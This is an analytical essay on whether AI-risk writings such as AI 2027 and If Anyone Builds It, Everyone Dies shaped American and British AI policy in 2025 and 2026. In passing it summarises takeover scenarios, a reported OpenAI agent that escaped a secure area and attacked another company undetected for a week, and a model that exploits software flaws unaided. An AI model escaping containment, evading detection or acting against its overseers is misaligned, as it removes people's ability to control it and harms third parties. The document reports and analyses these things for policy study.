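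There is good evidence that their circle supplied many of those people. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the British safety institute, had helped start a centre on AI governance inside Bostrom's institute. Bostrom's institute cited work by Paul Christiano in its 2016 submission to the White House, and in 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the American government's new institute. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Bostrom's institute.

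It is harder to show that the books produced these careers. Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, seven years before *Superintelligence*. Christiano and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, were working on the control of advanced AI before the book came out. Bostrom drew on ideas that this small community had been discussing for years. His book surely brought in new people, but the community would have had experts to offer governments without it.

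A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT and the warnings from company heads were enough to make governments act. After *Superintelligence* came out, governments did little about its warning for eight years, then acted within months of ChatGPT's release. Hinton and Bengio both said that recent progress in AI had changed their minds. Von der Leyen gave a similar reason in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), where she found it telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were asking for regulation. A warning from people who profit from a product is striking, although critics suspected that the companies wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford, or liked having their software described as immensely powerful.

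ChatGPT explains the timing of the government responses better than any book does, but it doesn't explain everything governments chose to do. A government reacting only to a popular chatbot would probably worry about fraud, fake images, privacy and jobs, and much of Biden's order was about these. Testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities and discussing loss of control at a summit are less obvious responses. Researchers in and around Bostrom's and Ord's institutes had been working on such ideas for years, so the ideas were ready when governments became willing to act.

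*Superintelligence* also had admirers among the company heads. Altman had praised it before he helped to found OpenAI, and Musk, his co-founder, had recommended it to millions of people. If Bostrom influenced policy through his readers, he did so partly through OpenAI, which released ChatGPT. Microsoft and Google then raced to put language models into their products, which Ord thought had made AI more dangerous. *Superintelligence* may therefore deserve some of the blame for that race as well as some of the credit for the safety institutes.

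## AI 2027, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the government decisions that followed

Donald Trump's second administration at first dismissed fears about AI. In February 2025, a month after Trump repealed Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". But by May 2026 officials were planning to review powerful models before release, an idea some of them had mocked when it was Biden's, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

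Two widely discussed warnings had come out in the meantime: the online scenario *AI 2027*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Vance had read *AI 2027*. He had also grown worried after a White House briefing on a model that could break into well-defended computers, and the dates suggest the briefing mattered more.

### A forecast and a demand

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how an American company might build machines cleverer than any person. They put the scenario online in April 2025, after about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and had written a similar forecast in 2021 that held up well. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the 2025 scenario to make it more engaging.

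The plot of AI 2027 depends on AI that speeds up AI research. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model to do the work of its own researchers, uses it to build a better model, and repeats the process. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5, which OpenBrain reaches in early 2026, means that a week of research with AI help achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier applies only to better methods, which it estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress only about a quarter faster (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25). In January 2027 a new model raises the multiplier to 3, which doubles the overall pace, and during that year AI overtakes people at every task.

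AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company stops to replace a model it can't trust with one it can check, and people stay in charge, though only a handful have much power. The authors endorsed neither course, calling the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". They later added a note that 2027 had been the most likely single year when they wrote, though their median guesses were somewhat later.

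*AI 2027* gives a minister reasons to worry but no policy to adopt. The same group, the AI Futures Project, published a proposal in 2026 called *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants the major powers to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that several companies in several countries advance slowly, over perhaps a decade.

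Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Californian institute MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. A computer adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can look inside to find out what goals it has. Those goals will probably differ from people's. This does little harm while the system is weak, but a much cleverer one would have no reason to keep people alive. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in MIRI, 2025).

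Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race by treaty, and MIRI published a draft treaty when the book appeared. Under the book's proposal, anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 would have to accept international monitoring, and governments would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Bostrom had wanted researchers to solve the problem before anyone built such a machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies are moving too fast for that.

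Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty is open to challenge. Toby Ord has pointed out that language models learn a great deal about human values from what people have written. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a machine can know what people value without caring about it. That is true, but it shows only that disaster is possible, not that it is certain.

### Who read them

Vance is the best-documented reader in power. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about his forecast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Soon afterwards Douthat interviewed Vance at the American embassy in Rome. Vance listed several worries about AI, including "a world where there is no cybersecurity", then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he had not listened to the podcast.

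Vance did not name Kokotajlo or *AI 2027*, but the timing leaves little doubt about what he meant. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People who wanted a pause disagreed about whether this was good news. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the exchange at length in *AI #117*, was pleasantly surprised and called it an "opening bid". Others thought the scenario had failed, since Vance's first thought was still the race with China. But Washington had treated most new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so it was arguably progress for a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable.

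Vance brought up *AI 2027* himself within weeks of its publication, which is good evidence that he read it but much weaker evidence that he believed it. In the same interview he predicted that AI would let truck drivers sleep more and earn more, although in that scenario machines surpass people at every task within a few years. He worried most about social trends, such as lonely teenagers forming relationships with chatbots.

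The evidence for the influence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is vaguer. MIRI reported in late 2025 that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had told its staff the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but it didn't name them or describe anything they had done as a result. The claim appeared in an appeal for $6 million in donations, so MIRI had a reason to present the book as a success. It also acknowledged that it "remains to be seen" how much would lead to action. At most, this is conceptual use by legislators, meaning that the book influenced their thinking but not a specific decision.

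MIRI did gain access to officials that autumn. A Canadian House of Commons committee invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to testify, and a MIRI researcher spoke to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers. The book may have helped, but MIRI's governance staff had been briefing officials before it came out.

The documented readers are Vice President Vance and some unnamed members of Congress, none of whom is a head of government. Vance could have passed the argument on to Trump, which would count as reaching a head of government, but nothing in his interview suggests that he did.

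### Washington after Mythos

Governments did much more about AI in 2026 than in 2025, and most of their decisions have a documented immediate cause:

| Date in 2026 | Decision or statement | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| April | Vance calls the heads of leading AI companies | A White House briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on early government access to models | Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws |
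| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Officials' security worries about a newly released model |
| July | Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister, gives his AI minister a seat at the cabinet table | Part of forming his government |
| September | Burnham tells Parliament that AI poses risks to national security | A newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld a model from British testers |
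| 30 November | Burnham warns of a "tipping point" and announces a cabinet committee | A letter from the AI Security Institute and talks with company heads |

Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous for general release and at first offered it to only a few dozen companies. The model had found flaws in software with a strong reputation for security, including the core of the Linux operating system, and could exploit them without human help. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance became increasingly concerned after the briefing and held a conference call where he told Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft that "we all need to work together on this."

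The call came about eleven months after Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. The administration continued to oppose AI regulation for most of that time. That spring, its officials were still pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop state bills on AI safety.

Reading the scenario may still have made the briefing easier to believe. In the story, the training that teaches a model to write code also makes it a good hacker, which is roughly what happened with Mythos. But a machine that could break into banks was alarming enough without the scenario. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, summoned the heads of several large banks that month to discuss the threat.

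Platformer attributes the administration's change of mind on reviewing models to Mythos. Its writer discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, but TheWrap gives much the same account. Officials discussed a review like the one Britain was developing. The American body that would carry it out already existed, because the administration had kept Biden's AI Safety Institute under a new name. Google, Microsoft and xAI promised early access before Trump signed anything.

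Trump nearly did not sign the order. He was due to approve a broader one on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios, 2026, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*).

The order he signed on 2 June lets companies volunteer their most advanced models for government examination up to 30 days before release, and it rules out compulsory licensing. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, explains that officials must design a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. That test fits a government worried about Mythos, but a government worried about the disaster in *AI 2027* would also have wanted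 to know whether a model might deceive its makers or resist their control.

Ten days later the administration acted much more harshly. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes a directive that suspended access to Anthropic's newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it switched the models off for everyone. They came back on 1 July. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government had found an enormous power without clear rules for using it.

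*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that senior officials first spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw a model voluntarily because they thought it posed a security risk. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the two sides were already in court when the directive arrived. This feud may have made officials less patient, but the security worry explains why they acted on the day they did.

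Neither text would have led anyone to this directive. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who used it, so they would see little point in checking users' nationality. The directive also did not stop Anthropic from training more powerful models.

### Burnham's change of priorities

Shortly before Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham or his team, who mainly hoped to use it to improve public services and spread its economic benefits beyond London. Two of his principal advisers on the subject had written books about AI. One book called for regulating technology platforms as "utilities for democracy", and the other was titled *AI Demystified*. Manthorpe wondered whether the team's priorities would survive "an AI shock".

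Burnham nevertheless gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table when he formed his government. He may have had reasons other than fear of catastrophe. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June had alarmed people in many countries that depended on American models, and *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) treated access to such models as one of the main problems facing the new government. Narayan said that week that countries had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI" or let it shape them.

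In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies racing towards self-improving AI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

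Burnham faced questions in the Commons on the day Hubinger posted his reply. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association report published by AJ Bell, describes a narrower exchange than its headline suggests. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about a Financial Times story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute that tests AI. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security", said it could also help keep people safer, and mentioned Narayan's seat in cabinet. The former minister Darren Jones wrote to him asking for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models.

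By 30 November Burnham sounded much more worried. He told the Liaison Committee, senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. "Nations must urgently come together to draw a line in the sand," he said (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Burnham also explained where this came from by reading aloud from a letter dated 29 November by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who lead the AI Security Institute. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Byrne (2026), one of the MPs questioning Burnham, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes another passage of the letter, which says there is "no reliable evidence" that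 current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

The letter was partly about AI systems doing AI research, the mechanism in *AI 2027*, and by then measurements of this were available. According to *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had reported that its models led 26% of its research work in August, under human supervision.

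Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. He told the committee that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails, which he called "President Trump's phrase". He said his intervention had come from those conversations, the institute, and talks with other leaders. This is very strong evidence of what prompted him, because he named his sources the same day and the government published the letter. None of those sources was a book. The letter and the meetings are enough to explain what he said, though a prime minister might prefer to cite official advice over a bestseller.

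Burnham had a topical example in a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take its online services down four days earlier, which he blamed on AI tools. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that Burnham told MPs he was confirming this, while Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it. Using AI to break into computers is also a different problem from AI escaping human control. The attack made the hearing more urgent, but it can't explain the whole policy, since Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

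The new decisions were fairly modest. Burnham will chair a cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will propose international standards. He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the wrong hands. Byrne pointed out that these overlap with a parliamentary report he and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier. The Budget already included another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence. The compact does not exist yet, and it is unclear whether the policy will last.

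### Laboratory staff, the Pope and ControlAI

People inside the laboratories have an advantage over authors because they know what the newest models can do, but they also face suspicion about their motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a possible value of $2 trillion when Coxon resigned, and some people dismissed the warnings as a way to make its products sound powerful. Coxon insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt", and his decision to leave the company and call it irresponsible makes that motive unlikely. Jones avoided the argument by writing in his letter that governments should step in whether the warnings were sincere or hype.

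The public warnings had little visible effect in September, when Burnham offered Parliament no new policy. Private conversations with company heads seem to have mattered more in November. Amodei and Hassabis could describe their own results to him and answer his questions about what governments should do, which an author can rarely do. But a prime minister who relies on company heads learns mainly what they choose to tell him, so the institute's independent testing matters.

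Vance had hoped for guidance from outside the American government. In the 2025 interview he said it was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI, and that he had discussed the subject with Pope Leo XIV that day. A year later Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching. Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz report in *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers* that he called for AI to be "disarmed" and urged strong regulation against dangers such as war and economic upheaval. OSV News photographed Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, shaking hands with the Pope at the encyclical's presentation on 25 May 2026.

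Vance, a Catholic, said he had not yet read all of the encyclical (Scanlon, *Vance says Pope Leo's new encyclical 'sounds very profound'*). It did not make American policy noticeably stricter. Trump had been due to sign the broader order four days before the encyclical's presentation, and he signed the weaker one eight days after it. By September Vance was speaking of "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). The remark is closer to his long-standing discomfort with machines that imitate people than to a fear of extinction.

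Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, ask lawmakers for meetings, explain the danger from superintelligence, and invite them to support a public statement. They had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers supported the campaign by July 2026. That is less than a tenth of the members of both houses of Parliament, but a large number for a subject that few of them discussed five years ago.

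The campaign wants the government to formally recognise superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security. Burnham's answer in September used similar language about AI in general, and his November statement went further, but neither was the formal recognition ControlAI had asked for. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, welcomed Narayan's place in cabinet without claiming credit for it. ControlAI probably made it easier for a prime minister to raise the subject, because a fair number of MPs had already heard the argument and would not ridicule it, but its effect on Burnham's decisions is harder to identify.

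Briefing lawmakers still has advantages over a book. A lawmaker can interrupt a briefing to ask what the government should do, then sign something while still interested. The Brazilian mayors who attended a talk on tax reminder letters also learned what to put in them. A reader frightened by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets a draft treaty, which no single legislator can adopt.

### Did the texts prepare the ground?

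The best argument for their influence is that people need help understanding why dangerous events matter. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI noticed. Berger told Ahmed that she could not believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find the story. Someone who had read *AI 2027* would have understood at once why it mattered, because in the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model could break into other computers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped.

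Without a theory like this, officials might have seen Mythos simply as a useful weapon. Some did, since the National Security Agency was soon using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Ideas about dangerous capabilities and early testing gave the government another way to respond.

But those ideas were older than either text. The mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines in 1965, and Bostrom made the same process central to *Superintelligence*. The British institute, which Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with creating, had been testing models for well over a year when *AI 2027* appeared. If any book influenced the letter of 29 November, it was more likely *Superintelligence* than the two texts from 2025, because of the people it brought into the field.

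The texts and the laboratories' warnings also share a source. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he wrote about OpenBrain, and researchers at several companies had worried for years about losing control of AI. If Hubinger's post sounds like *AI 2027*, the most likely reason is that both came out of the same discussions. Similarly, Al Gore's climate book and his climate diplomacy had a common cause.

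The dates suggest that events influenced these decisions more than the books did. When Vance called the company heads, *AI 2027* had been available for a year and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about seven months, yet American policy had hardly changed. It changed within weeks of Mythos, and the measures mostly addressed hacking and foreign access, the risks Mythos had made officials worry about. In Britain, Burnham came to office with other priorities and changed them as evidence arrived from his advisers and the companies.

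The two texts probably had a small effect on the decisions of 2026, and perhaps a larger one on how people talked about those decisions. If *AI 2027* did influence a decision, it most likely led Vance to take the Mythos briefing more seriously, or respond to it faster, because he had already read a story in which something similar happened. That would be useful in an emergency, but almost impossible to detect, because the briefing would have alarmed most vice presidents anyway.

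### Does talk of extinction put officials off?

Campaigners disagree about how frankly to describe the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally, and write that they "are not exaggerating for effect". Such bluntness makes some sense. According to thezvi, many people who heard the title assumed that it was hyperbole or that it was really about jobs, so a gentler warning has little chance of being understood. Officials who hear only about fake images and fraud will write rules about those problems, which will do nothing to stop a race to build superintelligence.

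Talk of extinction also gives opponents an easy target. Sacks accused the people warning about AI of "fearmongering" to get rules that would favour them, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. Critics can also attack a very confident claim for its confidence alone. When one asked whether the title meant that the chance of death was 100%, Yudkowsky replied that book titles are short and almost never include probabilities. That is a fair answer, but a minister who has seen only the cover won't have seen it. Carl Sagan had a similar problem with nuclear winter, because his starkest forecasts made later, milder ones look like a refutation.

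The officials who acted in 2026 mostly avoided the word "extinction". De Zoete and Burnikell wrote of "significant consequences for harm" and stressed their uncertainty. Burnham told MPs that he did not want "to create a sense that all is doom", and in the same answer spoke about AI's benefits for health and productivity. ControlAI tells lawmakers about extinction but asks them to recognise a security threat, a category for which governments already have departments and budgets.

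This does not prove that talk of extinction repels officials. Vance mocked "hand-wringing" in February 2025, but three months later he discussed a pause after reading a story in which AI kills nearly everyone. More than 125 British lawmakers have backed a campaign whose leader calls superintelligence an existential threat. These lawmakers may have been the most open to the argument, though, and there is no count of those who listened but never replied.

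The messenger may matter as well as the wording. MIRI has the impression that people are more receptive to its concerns when they hear them through channels they already trust. This fits what happened in Britain, where Burnham gave a cautious answer on the day a stranger at Anthropic warned of extinction and a much stronger one after his own institute wrote to him. But the letter also came later, when there was more evidence and a cyberattack was in the news, so it is unclear whether he was responding to the messenger or the message. ControlAI could learn more by describing extinction to a randomly chosen half of the lawmakers it briefs and only security risks to the other half, then counting how many in each group support the campaign.
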